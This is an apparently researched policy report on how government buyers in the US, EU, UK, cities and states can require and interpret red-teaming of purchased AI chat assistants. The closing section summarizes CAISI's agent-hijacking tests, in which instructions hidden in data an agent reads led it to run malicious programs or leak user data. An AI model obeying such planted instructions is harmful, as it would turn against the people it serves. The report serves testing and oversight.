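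Voluntary access can also disappear. A developer that expects bad test results to lead to export controls has a reason to send fewer model versions or send them later. It can also avoid testing required by a federal contract by refusing the contract, but then it loses the revenue. Agencies would be unwise to drop their own right to test because CAISI has access.

### Using results that CAISI has not published

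In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out Trump's order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI still released its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

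CAISI still publishes guidance, so agencies can learn from it how to run a test even if they can't see the results of CAISI's own tests. For example, its draft on how to measure uplift, the extra help a person gets from a model, is open for comment until February 22, 2027, according to NIST.

The center's independence is also in doubt. The Associated Press found that one director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the center's officials now report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties might bring more money. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In June the House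 Science Committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

A buyer can conclude very little if CAISI has published nothing about a model. CAISI may have tested it and found nothing, found something serious and kept it confidential, or never tested it.

Suppose a contracting officer is choosing between two chat assistants, and CAISI has found that the model behind one, with its safeguards removed, is far better at breaking into networks than the other. The officer may never hear about the finding. A colleague who took part in the test might know, but Trump's order lets the framework restrict who can see what the government learns and how the government uses it, and CAISI's agreements may contain similar limits. If the finding is classified, the officer would also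 need the right clearance.

Even a contracting officer who knows what CAISI found can't easily use it in an award decision. In a formal competition, an agency has to judge bids on the criteria in the solicitation and record its reasons. A losing bidder can challenge those reasons, and an agency that relied on a finding it couldn't discuss would have a weak defense unless it had authority to protect the evidence. Using the finding would also be unfair to a company whose model CAISI had tested if its competitor had never submitted one.

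The officer can do better by using the solicitation to ask every bidder whether CAISI tested the version on offer, in which configuration, and what the developer fixed afterward. The officer can also request the results, as Young's 2024 memo allowed agencies to do with reports from CAISI's predecessor. A developer's agreement may prevent it from sharing them, and a developer that can share them will be more willing to share good reports than bad ones. The officer should therefore request every report, with a signed statement that the list is complete. If the statement is false, the government could have a claim for breach or even fraud.

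The agency can also test both products itself and base the award on the results. If CAISI's agreement permits it, CAISI could advise the agency to include network intrusion tasks without revealing why. The agency could show these results to the bidders and defend them in a protest. But the test would cover the commercial versions, so it might not show the difference that CAISI found with the safeguards removed. To measure that difference, the agency would have to require bidders to provide access to versions without safeguards, which a reseller could do only if the developer agreed.

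## European public buyers: model clauses and the AI Act

In the United States, developers decide whether to let CAISI test a model. European Union law requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to run adversarial tests on their own models, record the results and report serious incidents to a regulator, even if no public body buys the product. But a ministry that buys a chat assistant built on one of these models receives little of this information. It can ask for more in its contract, and the European Commission has published model contract clauses it can use. However, the clauses never mention general-purpose models, and the annex where a buyer would set a pass mark is blank.

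### Where the clauses came from

The City of Amsterdam wrote its own terms for buying algorithmic systems in 2018. In *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Jeroen Naves of the Dutch law firm Pels Rijcken turned those terms into clauses that any public body in the EU could attach to a contract. Naves took much of the content from the draft AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which lawmakers were still negotiating. A Commission-backed network of public buyers released that version for voluntary trials, according to the European Commission's *EU model contractual AI clauses to pilot in procurements of AI*.

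The network published updated clauses on March 5, 2025, nine months after the EU adopted the Act, as Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* reports. The update has a full version for "high-risk" AI, a light version for other AI, and a commentary. In the Act, "high-risk" mostly refers to how AI is used, such as to screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. A powerful chat assistant used to draft letters usually falls outside the category, much as it did under the US memos.

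Both versions are voluntary, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*. The disclaimer in the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) describes the text as a working document, not an official position, and leaves full responsibility with the buyer. Naves left acceptance, payment and liability to the main agreement, so a buyer that adds the clauses to a weak agreement will still have poor remedies, even though the testing terms are good.

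### Testing, documents and audits

Under Article 2 of the full version, the supplier must look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights before delivering the system. These include risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that people can be expected to attempt. The supplier must then test whether its safeguards work against those risks and, if the buyer asks, repeat the tests in the buyer's environment.

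This is closer to a red-teaming duty than anything in GSA's clause, which leaves adversarial testing to the government. An employee persuading an assistant to write attack code is an easily foreseeable misuse. But the word "red-teaming" never appears, and a supplier could argue that stolen company data does not harm health, safety or fundamental rights. A buyer concerned about cyberattacks or weapons information should name those risks in the contract.

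Three changes between the 2023 and 2025 versions affect the tests:

- Testing must now use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, which prevents a supplier from choosing a flattering measure afterward. The clauses leave open who sets them.
- The risks now include only those that design, development or better technical information can reasonably reduce. A supplier might place a model's underlying ability to help with weapons outside that limit.
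- In 2023 the remaining risk had to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable by the Supplier". The 2025 version dropped "reasonably", and with it the buyer's best argument against a careless judgment.

By delivery, the supplier must provide enough documentation for the buyer or a third party to assess whether the system complies. This documentation includes test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, which improves on Young's 2024 memo because that covered only "relevant" outside tests. The supplier must also describe any pre-trained model it took from another company, how it modified that model, and the license. But the clauses bind only the supplier, and an integrator may never have received the developer's test reports.

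After delivery, the supplier must keep the system in line with the clauses until the contract ends, and the clauses define the system to include new versions. If an update weakens an assistant that has passed its tests, the supplier must correct the problem immediately and inform the buyer.

The buyer may audit the supplier once per calendar year and after any "substantial modification". The supplier must provide information, make staff available for interviews and give access to its premises. An independent auditor can carry out the audit, and the buyer may publish the conclusions. If the audit finds defects, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline, and a supplier that misses it is automatically in default. The buyer pays the auditor. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its time, unless the supplier turns out to have broken the clauses.

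These audit rights suit a company that builds and runs its own system, but they are less useful for a hosted language model, because visiting the integrator's offices won't give the auditor access to the developer's servers. The audit article also doesn't expressly let the buyer send attack prompts to the live product. A modification isn't "substantial" if the supplier planned for it in its first conformity assessment, which the supplier carries out itself. An integrator that lists "periodic model updates" in that assessment could argue that replacing the whole model doesn't trigger another audit.

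According to the article-by-article comparison in the Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map*, the light version keeps the testing and documentation terms but leaves out the audit section, the quality management system and the conformity assessment. It is stricter in two places, making it mandatory to help the buyer assess effects on fundamental rights and to explain individual decisions, which are both optional in the full version. A ministry buying a general chat assistant would normally start from the light version and would be wise to add the audit article from the full one.

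### The blank annexes

Article 8 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, safety and cybersecurity". The accuracy levels go in Annex G, which contains only an instruction to describe them. Annex H, on robustness and security, lists several kinds of attack, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It also lists countermeasures that a solution "may include, where appropriate".

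The procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells is the main critic of the clauses. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, he calls Article 8 an "empty shell" and considers the 2025 changes very minor. He expects buyers to fill the annexes by citing technical standards or by asking bidders what they propose. Either way, the buyer becomes a "rule-taker". The few public bodies with enough expertise to write serious requirements would probably have written them without the clauses, and the others may think that attaching the clauses solves the problem. Sanchez-Graells wants a library of worked-out options for each annex, and an independent authority that must approve AI purchases and certify the standards behind them.

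He is right about the numbers, but the full version's audits, signed reports and continuing duty to comply have some force even if Annex G is empty. The law firm Baker McKenzie also called some of the earlier version's underlying assumptions "questionable" and advised buyers to use the clauses with caution.

A pass threshold should account for chance. Suppose a ministry plans to send an assistant 600 attack requests and wants no more than 1 percent to succeed, so it writes "at most six successes" into the annex. An assistant with a true success rate of exactly 1 percent would pass only about 61 percent of the time, while one with a rate of 2 percent would still pass about 4 percent of the time. The ministry could allow more successes or send more requests, but it should decide before bidding starts, because a supplier that fails by one successful attack will raise the issue.

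There is little evidence that public bodies use the clauses. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* provides the three documents but no results from the pilots that began in 2023. The Oregon State Bar describes the clauses as "rapidly becoming" a source of best practice for private companies, but cites law firms' recommendations rather than signed contracts. In May 2026, the OECD's *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* still listed the light version as a working document.

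### What the law requires of the largest models

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs, as the compliance guide *GPAI models* notes. A common rule of thumb for estimating the figure is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it comes to 1.2 × 10^25, and the extra duties apply. The two models might be almost equally good at writing attack code, so a buyer shouldn't treat a model below the threshold as harmless.

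Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires the developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (red-teaming). Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that they should evaluate a model before its first release and that testers may be internal or independent.

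The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No US law described so far is comparable. A developer can avoid GSA's clause by turning down the contract, but it can avoid Article 55 only by keeping its model off the EU market.

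The Act doesn't specify how many attacks are enough or who should carry them out. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. Its safety chapter names four risks that developers of systemic-risk models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three closely match Biden's definition of a dual-use model.

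Developers that sign the chapter commit to sending the AI Office a Model Report when they release a model. The report covers the risk analysis, the test results, the safeguards and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Developers also commit to having qualified outside evaluators test the model. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The first exception could cover many minor updates.

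The Code is voluntary. In 2025 Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the safety chapter. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in summer 2026, describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". Signing one doesn't create a presumption that a developer complies with the law. For a buyer, a signature mainly means that the developer should have a Model Report.

### Who sees the red-teaming results

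The AI Office receives the test results, while a company that builds a product on the model, which the Act calls a downstream provider, gets a shorter set of documents. The European Commission's *Recital 101* explains that these companies need to understand a model to integrate it and meet their own legal obligations. The required list in ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)* starts with the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date and relevant software versions, and does not include adversarial test results.

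The Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) makes the same division between documents for the AI Office and documents for downstream providers. A downstream provider can request further information needed to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and a developer that signed the chapter should normally answer within 14 days. An integrator could reasonably use such a request to ask which attacks still work, though the developer could also reasonably cite trade secrets in response.

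A ministry that only uses the finished product is a "deployer", and the model's developer does not have to give it any documents. Some information may be public, because signatories of the safety chapter agree to publish a summary of their Model Report where this is necessary to manage systemic risks. But they can remove sensitive details, and the summary may leave out failure rates. European buyers therefore face the same problem as a US contracting officer who can't see CAISI's findings, although in Europe the tests must at least take place.

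Developers of free, open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold don't have to supply the standard documents. An integrator that retrains a model doesn't necessarily take on the developer's duties either. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, under the Commission's July 2025 guidance, the integrator becomes responsible for the modified model, as a rough guide, only if the changes used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Extra training far below that limit can weaken a model's refusals, so an integrator could undo some of the safeguards the developer tested without having to retest the model under Article 55.

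### The delay to the high-risk rules

The 2026 regulation postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed slow progress in setting up national authorities and late technical standards, which Sanchez-Graells expected buyers to copy into the blank annexes. The regulation did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* stresses.

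Public buyers may wait even longer for the law's protection. If a supplier lawfully sold the first unit of a high-risk system in November 2027, it could sell the same unchanged design to a ministry in 2028 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Until then, the ministry would get the Act's tests and documents only if its contract required them. According to the commentary on the model clauses, which the Oregon State Bar quotes, the clauses were meant to cover this kind of gap and apply "until the AI Act is fully applicable".

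### A ministry buys a chat assistant

Suppose a ministry buys a chat assistant from an integrator that 8,000 staff will use to draft letters and summarize documents. The assistant uses another company's hosted model, which is above the threshold.

| What the ministry wants | What the law provides | What the contract has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tests on the model | The developer must run and document them | A copy or summary of the results |
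| Attack tests on the finished assistant | No general duty for an office assistant | Tests before delivery, with the ministry's own documents and settings |
| A pass mark | None | A number in the annexes |
| A chance to test for itself | Access for regulators | Permission to attack the live assistant |
| News of model changes | Updated documents for the integrator | Notice to the ministry, with time to test again |
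| News of serious incidents | A report to the AI Office | A copy for the ministry |
| A remedy | Orders and fines | Repair, refund, suspension or a right to leave |

The ministry can't rely on the regulator, for the reasons in the last row. A fine may persuade a developer to fix its model, but the money doesn't compensate the ministry, and an investigation could outlast the contract.

The AI Act itself requires one safeguard. A new ban, which applies from December 2, 2026, covers child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company may not sell a system in the EU if such output is foreseeable and reproducible, unless the system has reasonable and adequate protections. The 2026 regulation gives refusal training, filters and abuse detection as examples. If the ministry's assistant can make images, the supplier must have such protections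 even if the contract doesn't require them. There is no equivalent rule for attack code. A supplier that adds safeguards for the EU may have to disclose them to US agencies, which can ask about changes made for foreign regulators.

The ministry should also describe its intended uses precisely, because the intended purpose determines which misuse the supplier has to foresee and which changes count as substantial. If it uses the full version, it should correct the definition of "intended purpose", which refers to Annex B, on data, instead of Annex A, which has the space for describing the purpose.

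It could matter even more if staff start using the assistant to decide who qualifies for benefits. That is a high-risk use, and once the postponed rules apply, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in this way takes on the provider's legal duties. The ministry would then be responsible for tests and documents it had expected someone else to supply. The integrator would have to help by providing information and technical access, and the 2026 regulation added fines for refusing. But the integrator would not have to help if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, and a cautious integrator will do that in its standard terms.

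The ministry can borrow wording for some of this from *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), published by the Society for Computers and Law, a British association of technology lawyers. The document has separate terms on general-purpose AI, misuse and serious incidents. One clause covers a model that regulators reclassify as a systemic risk during the contract, which the Commission's clauses don't address.

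### Purchasing guidance in the United Kingdom

The UK is outside the AI Act, and its government gives buyers advice on testing instead of model clauses. Its 2020 guidelines for AI procurement recommend assembling a team with varied skills, assessing risks before going to market and planning for the system's whole life. They also advise buyers to avoid "black box" algorithms. Taken literally, that advice would prevent a department from buying any large language model, though it made sense for a program that scores benefit claims.

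The UK government's AI Playbook of February 2025 directly addresses generative AI and tells officials to involve their purchasing colleagues from the start. A separate procurement notice from the same month suggests questions for bidders about how they would use AI to deliver a service. A bidder can meet this request by answering truthfully, even if its safeguards are weak. Departments can go further, as the Home Office did when it used test results to help choose a face recognition algorithm. They can also ask whether a model is on sale in the EU. If it is above the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold, its developer should already have red-teaming records for the EU regulator, and a large department may be able to negotiate a copy.

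## City and state buyers: what happens when the purchaser has little leverage

A large British department may be able to negotiate a copy of a developer's red-teaming records, and GSA can make its clause override commercial terms because suppliers want to sell to the federal government. A city that pays a few thousand dollars a year for a chatbot has much less leverage, and often its staff don't negotiate a contract at all.

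### How AI gets into city offices

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most of the employees worked in information technology or innovation departments. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves and depended on vendors.

In a full competitive purchase, a city publishes its requirements, scores the bids and negotiates a contract with the winner. The employees described several routes that skip some or all of these steps:

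- An employee buys a cheap subscription with a city purchasing card, because the price is below the limit at which competitive bidding becomes compulsory.
- A company, foundation or university provides the tool free.
- The city "piggybacks" on a contract that another government has already negotiated.
- A vendor adds AI features to software the city already uses.

When a city uses free or cheap tools, it accepts the vendor's terms of use as they are. When it buys through another government's contract, it often doesn't reopen that contract to add its own terms. Any testing clause in the city's standard contract doesn't cover products acquired on these existing terms.

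One purchasing director said that the price limits exist to "triage risk", which assumes that expensive projects are the risky ones. That assumption fails for AI models, since a $20 subscription may give an employee the same model as a million-dollar contract. An IT director in a large city said it was hard to find out about small purchases until after departments had made them. Another large city sent everything, including donations, through a central review, so cities can close this gap.

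### Asking vendors for test results

Vendors often didn't provide basic information unless the city asked. In one chatbot purchase, the city and the vendor never discussed the risk of false answers. When employees did ask, vendors often cited intellectual property. Some refused to break down their accuracy figures by demographic group, and some wouldn't fill in a standard questionnaire. One city bought a gunshot detection system, but the vendor supplied neither performance evaluations nor advice on how to do them, so staff had to invent their own measures.

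Performance figures from vendors didn't always help cities. A privacy specialist described asking vendors for their R-squared value, a measure of how closely a model's predictions fit the data, and not knowing whether the answer was good. Vendors also tested on their own private data, so cities couldn't compare scores across products.

Cities had to sign a contract before they could use a system behind a vendor's paywall. Once problems appeared, three employees regretted the terms they had negotiated. The missing terms included obligations to remedy harms and, in some cases, a way to refuse new AI features or stop the vendor from training on city data. Employees had to negotiate who would pay if someone sued the city for bias. One contract limited the city to five support calls.

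Whether a city could refuse a purchase depended partly on its own rules. One IT director canceled a purchase after the vendor told her that basic performance information was "proprietary". She could do this because city policy required an AI review and she had the authority to enforce it. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and purchases that did not meet the city's standards often went ahead.

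Interviews with 19 people in seven cities are good evidence of how a purchase can bypass a testing clause, but not of how often it happens. They therefore can't establish Johnson and colleagues' conclusion that governments acquire most AI outside formal bidding. The researchers found the cities through personal contacts, and most were large. Smaller cities probably have even less leverage, so the study may understate the problem. The researchers also interviewed no vendors, who might have described some of the refusals differently.

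### The GovAI Coalition's shared templates

San José met the same reluctance when it asked companies about privacy and data use. It proposed working with other governments, and about 50 agencies attended the first meeting in November 2023, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. The resulting GovAI Coalition published its first templates in March 2024, when it had more than 150 member agencies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). By June 2026 the coalition had members in 900 agencies.

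Two of the templates concern vendors. The first, the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, includes questions about a system's purpose, training data, performance and independent evaluations. It also asks vendors to describe every configuration option and the default settings, which can help a buyer tell whether a test result applies to the version it will use.

The second template is a set of standard contract clauses. The GovAI Coalition's outline for them lists 11 topics, including performance, bias, incident response, ongoing monitoring and auditing. It does not include misuse or red-teaming, although the clauses were meant to supplement a city's existing cybersecurity terms. A vendor that signs must have a plan for AI incidents, fix them when they occur, and give the government a way to monitor and audit performance. Most cities in the interview study planned to adopt only the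 clauses they considered most important. The study does not report how many vendors signed or refused the clauses.

The evidence about the FactSheet is better. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. Vendors usually explained clearly what their product was for, but 21 of the 39 FactSheets gave no performance results. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a measure, such as word error rate, without giving a figure. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset.

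One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but didn't describe the test questions, so a buyer couldn't tell whether they resembled questions its residents would ask. Another vendor, when asked about performance, reported how much time its product saved on writing reports.

Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed nine vendor representatives and ten public employees to find out why the answers gave so little detail. Vendors worried that competitors could get the forms through public records requests. Many had built their products on another company's model and didn't have the information needed to answer. Others saw the form as advertising, which is understandable because the coalition publishes many completed forms in a searchable registry. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, not whether it is accurate.

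All nine vendor representatives came from firms with at most 200 employees, so the interviews don't show how a company such as Microsoft or OpenAI decides what to disclose. The 39 forms may also make the market look better than it is, because they come from vendors willing to fill one in. Kuehnert and colleagues worked with the coalition during the study but still advised it not to certify products based on FactSheets alone. They see the form as a way to start a conversation, with independent audits, pilots or tests to follow. That seems right, because a city can use a blank performance section to decide which test to ask for next.

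### California's purchasing rules

California has far more buying power than a city, and it once had a stricter version of the FactSheet. In 2024, bidders that didn't submit the state's generative AI form faced disqualification, according to the California Department of General Services. The state abolished the form the next year, according to the department's *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025). Bidders must now notify the state if they will supply generative AI or use it in a way that materially affects the work. The department's chief information officer then assesses the risk.

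These rules apply to purchases of any size, with some exceptions, according to the California Department of General Services' *Chapter 2300*. This closes the purchasing-card gap on paper. Contract managers must also watch for AI that a supplier adds or modifies later.

A California state contract must include the Department of Technology's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025) if the risk is moderate or high. The supplier must measure the accuracy, relevance and bias of the system's output over time and share the measurements and the underlying output on request. The state can audit output quality at any time with reasonable notice. It also gets reasonable access to security logs at no cost, which could help it investigate an employee who had obtained attack code. But the provisions don't require red-teaming, and a supplier could argue that the right to audit output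 quality doesn't allow the state to attack the live system.

California's general terms come closer to a safeguard requirement. A version in the California Department of General Services' *Generative AI ITGP* requires the AI to be "reasonably well-designed to avoid harmful, offensive, dangerous, and unlawful impact". An assistant that wrote malware for anyone who asked would arguably violate that term, though the state would have to prove that the design was unreasonable. The same terms make the supplier liable for false output that damages the work, which is a stricter duty than the "reasonable efforts" GSA accepted.

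On March 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new certifications for suppliers. Under the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), companies would "attest to and explain" their safeguards against misuse, such as illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The list is open-ended, so agencies could add cyberattacks or weapons. The Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) presented the order as a way to "raise the bar" for AI companies.

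The order asked only for recommendations, due by July 28, and did not require suppliers to certify anything. The State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language*, which sets out wording that contracts must include, mentions no such certification. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) says the order lacks the force of law and doesn't tell agencies to re-examine existing contracts. Even if the state later requires an attestation, it would give the buyer a statement it can hold the supplier to but would not provide test results.

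*California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up*, a Bloomberg Government commentary, argues that vendors can't afford to lose California's business. That may be true of companies that already sell a lot to the state, but Anthropic gave up Pentagon work over two contract terms, so even a large customer can't always get the terms it wants.

Newsom also told the state's chief information security officer to review new federal designations of companies as supply chain risks. If the officer considers a designation improper, the state will issue guidance so that its agencies can keep buying from the company. The order came less than four weeks after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic. A supplier that loses federal customers for insisting on its own safeguards could therefore still sell to state agencies.

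### What state contracts contain

Kim and Kesari (2026) classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah for *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, published by the Federation of American Scientists. They found that 77 percent were boilerplate. Transparency terms, such as audit rights and reporting duties, made up 5.3 percent. Cybersecurity terms made up 3.0 percent, and fairness and accountability terms, such as bias testing, made up 2.4 percent.

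These percentages may be less bad than they sound. The average contract in the sample has about 18 provisions. Transparency provisions make up 5.3 percent of the total, or about 200, which would be nearly one per contract if they were spread evenly. A single well-written audit right can be enough where five vague reporting duties may achieve nothing. The share of contracts with no right to test would be a more useful figure.

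Kim and Kesari want states to adopt three reforms: standard clauses based on NIST's risk framework, closer review of riskier purchases, and mandatory fact sheets when a state awards or renews a contract. They summarize their approach to renewals as "no test, no renewal". They cite Michigan, where an automated system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. They write that neither the contract for that system nor the one for its replacement had meaningful terms on independent performance audits.

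The fact sheet is the weakest of these proposals. Making it mandatory would produce more forms, but a vendor could still write "proprietary" in the performance section. The renewal rule would give the vendor a financial reason to produce results. But state AI contracts last seven years on average in another dataset that Kim and Kesari cite, so a state that buys an assistant now might have to wait until 2033 to use its leverage. The plan therefore needs the shorter contracts they call for.

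### Buying and testing together

The most direct way for governments with little leverage to gain more is to buy jointly. One "lead state" runs a competition and negotiates a contract that other governments can order from. More than four in five of the state AI contracts in the same dataset went through the joint program of the National Association of State Procurement Officials. California also lets local governments order from some of its statewide contracts, according to the California Department of Technology.

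Every participant in a shared contract inherits the lead state's omissions. If Utah forgets to ask for notice of model changes, a city in Ohio that orders from the same contract won't get it either, and the vendor has little reason to reopen the terms for one small customer. Cities should press for testing terms while the lead state is still drafting its request for bids.

Governments can share tests as well as contracts. Suppose an outside laboratory charges $60,000 to red-team a chat assistant. A city that pays $12,000 a year for the assistant would not commission the work alone, but 40 cities could do it for $1,500 each. The laboratory would test the version they all use, and each city would then run a smaller test with its own documents and settings. The contract should let the cities share the report with one another and specify what they may withhold from the public, because a public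 list of working attacks would help attackers.

Cities could also rely on tests that someone else requires. CAISI's findings would be useful if it published more of them. In July 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring annual independent audits of major frontier developers, and in September California created a framework for independent verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A city could ask bidders for the resulting reports and include a right to future reports in its contract. But an audit of the developer might not cover a reseller's chatbot, and complying with state law doesn't guarantee that a system will resist attack.

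California may go further. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), released in November, would require independent safety testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and let the state order an emergency shutdown. These are proposals for regulation rather than purchasing terms, so if they became law, a town with no bargaining power would benefit from the tests as much as a large agency. Several of the city employees similarly thought vendors should have to meet basic standards to enter the market, so that each city didn't have to negotiate for those standards itself.

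A city can easily refuse to buy an optional product. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Refusing is much harder when the AI is part of software the whole city depends on, and several employees couldn't switch off features they hadn't asked for. Cities need to keep an alternative available and a copy of their data in a form another supplier can use.

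### When the demands are too heavy

A small company may not have a lawyer to review 11 new clauses or $60,000 for a red team. If a city demands both, it may get bids only from large companies, which can absorb the cost but are the hardest to bargain with. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail, and that even the strictest contract is no failsafe.

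Kim and Kesari reply that standard clauses help small firms because firms then know in advance what governments expect. That is plausible for paperwork, since a firm can reuse one set of answers for 50 customers. But standard clauses don't help when a firm can't get information from the developer of the underlying model. A city could accept the developer's existing test report for the model and ask the small firm to test only what the firm added.

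Strict purchasing rules may also drive employees to tools the city hasn't approved. One IT director recalled an employee using a free transcription service that could have exposed residents' information. The incident doesn't show that strict rules were the cause, and the interview study didn't measure how often staff evade reviews. Still, employees have an obvious incentive to skip a three-month approval process when they can open a free account in two minutes.

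San José reduces the delay by approving low-risk requests without a full review. High-risk requests go through an impact assessment, a FactSheet, privacy and security reviews, and then testing and monitoring. But a review based only on the intended task would miss a powerful general assistant, as the federal categories do. Newsom's order complements San José's approach by telling agencies to give employees access to vetted AI tools for general use.

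## What red-teaming results can prove about a purchased model

Suppose a city gets a red-teaming report listing 300 attacks on a chat assistant, none of which worked. This is good news, but it doesn't show that other attacks would fail, and the tested product may differ from the one the city's staff will use.

### What a clean result leaves open

If each attack has the same chance *p* of getting a harmful answer, and the attacks are independent of one another, the chance of getting none in *n* attacks is

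(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a model has a failure rate of 1 percent, the chance that it shows no failures in 300 attacks is about 5 percent. A clean result in 300 attacks is therefore compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 1 percent. For any large test of *n* attacks with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence level is roughly 3/*n*.

| Attacks tested, none successful | Highest failure rate still allowed | Failures in a million similar uses at that rate | Attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
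|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 1% |

These are upper limits on the true rate, which could be zero. One successful attack in 300 attempts would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

The calculation assumes that the testers drew their attacks at random from those the product will face, that the failure rate stays the same from one try to the next, and that the testers recognized every harmful answer. The British face recognition tests came closer to meeting these conditions, because a photo of a stranger doesn't change in response to the software. Attackers adapt by dropping the approaches that fail, varying the ones that nearly work and copying what has worked for other people.

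The 63 percent in the table would not apply if the 1 percent average came from one wording in 100 that always works and 99 that never do. An attacker who tried all 100 would be certain to succeed, and one who had read about the right wording in an online forum would need only one try.

### More effort finds more failures

In January 2025 CAISI measured how much the testers' effort matters. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on AgentDojo, a public test suite from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messages and banking. The suite hides an attacker's instructions in the data that an AI agent reads. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at resisting the suite's standard attacks.

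The strongest of those standard attacks worked 11 percent of the time. CAISI's staff and British government red-teamers then developed attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks and holding others back for testing. Their best new attack worked 81 percent of the time on the held-back tasks. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about an agency's setup.

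Both measurements were of the same model. A supplier that ran only the standard attacks could have truthfully reported 11 percent, and a buyer would have had no way to tell that a more determined team could reach 81 percent.

CAISI also found that attacks across five malicious tasks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average, and that the average rose to 80 percent when testers tried each attack 25 times. If each try had independently had a 57 percent chance, 25 tries would almost always have produced a success. The attacks must therefore have failed repeatedly on some tasks and succeeded easily on others. This means the simple formula can overstate the chances of an attacker who repeats one attack. It also understates the chances of one who keeps inventing new attacks.

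The 57 percent average also combined very different harms. One of the five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to download and run a malicious program, which succeeded often and could enable further attacks. Stealing a large amount of the user's data succeeded less often but would do far more damage. A buyer needs the success rate for each task, because the average could fall while the rate for the most dangerous task rose.

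Public competitions bring in many more attackers than a hired team has, and prize money gives them a reason to continue after the team would have run out of paid hours. In the contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), security researchers competed for money on Gray Swan Arena by trying to make AI agents produce malicious code, misinformation and unlawful content, among other things. The organizers add successful attacks to their benchmarks and update the rankings continuously, so scores from March and September may come from tests of different difficulty.

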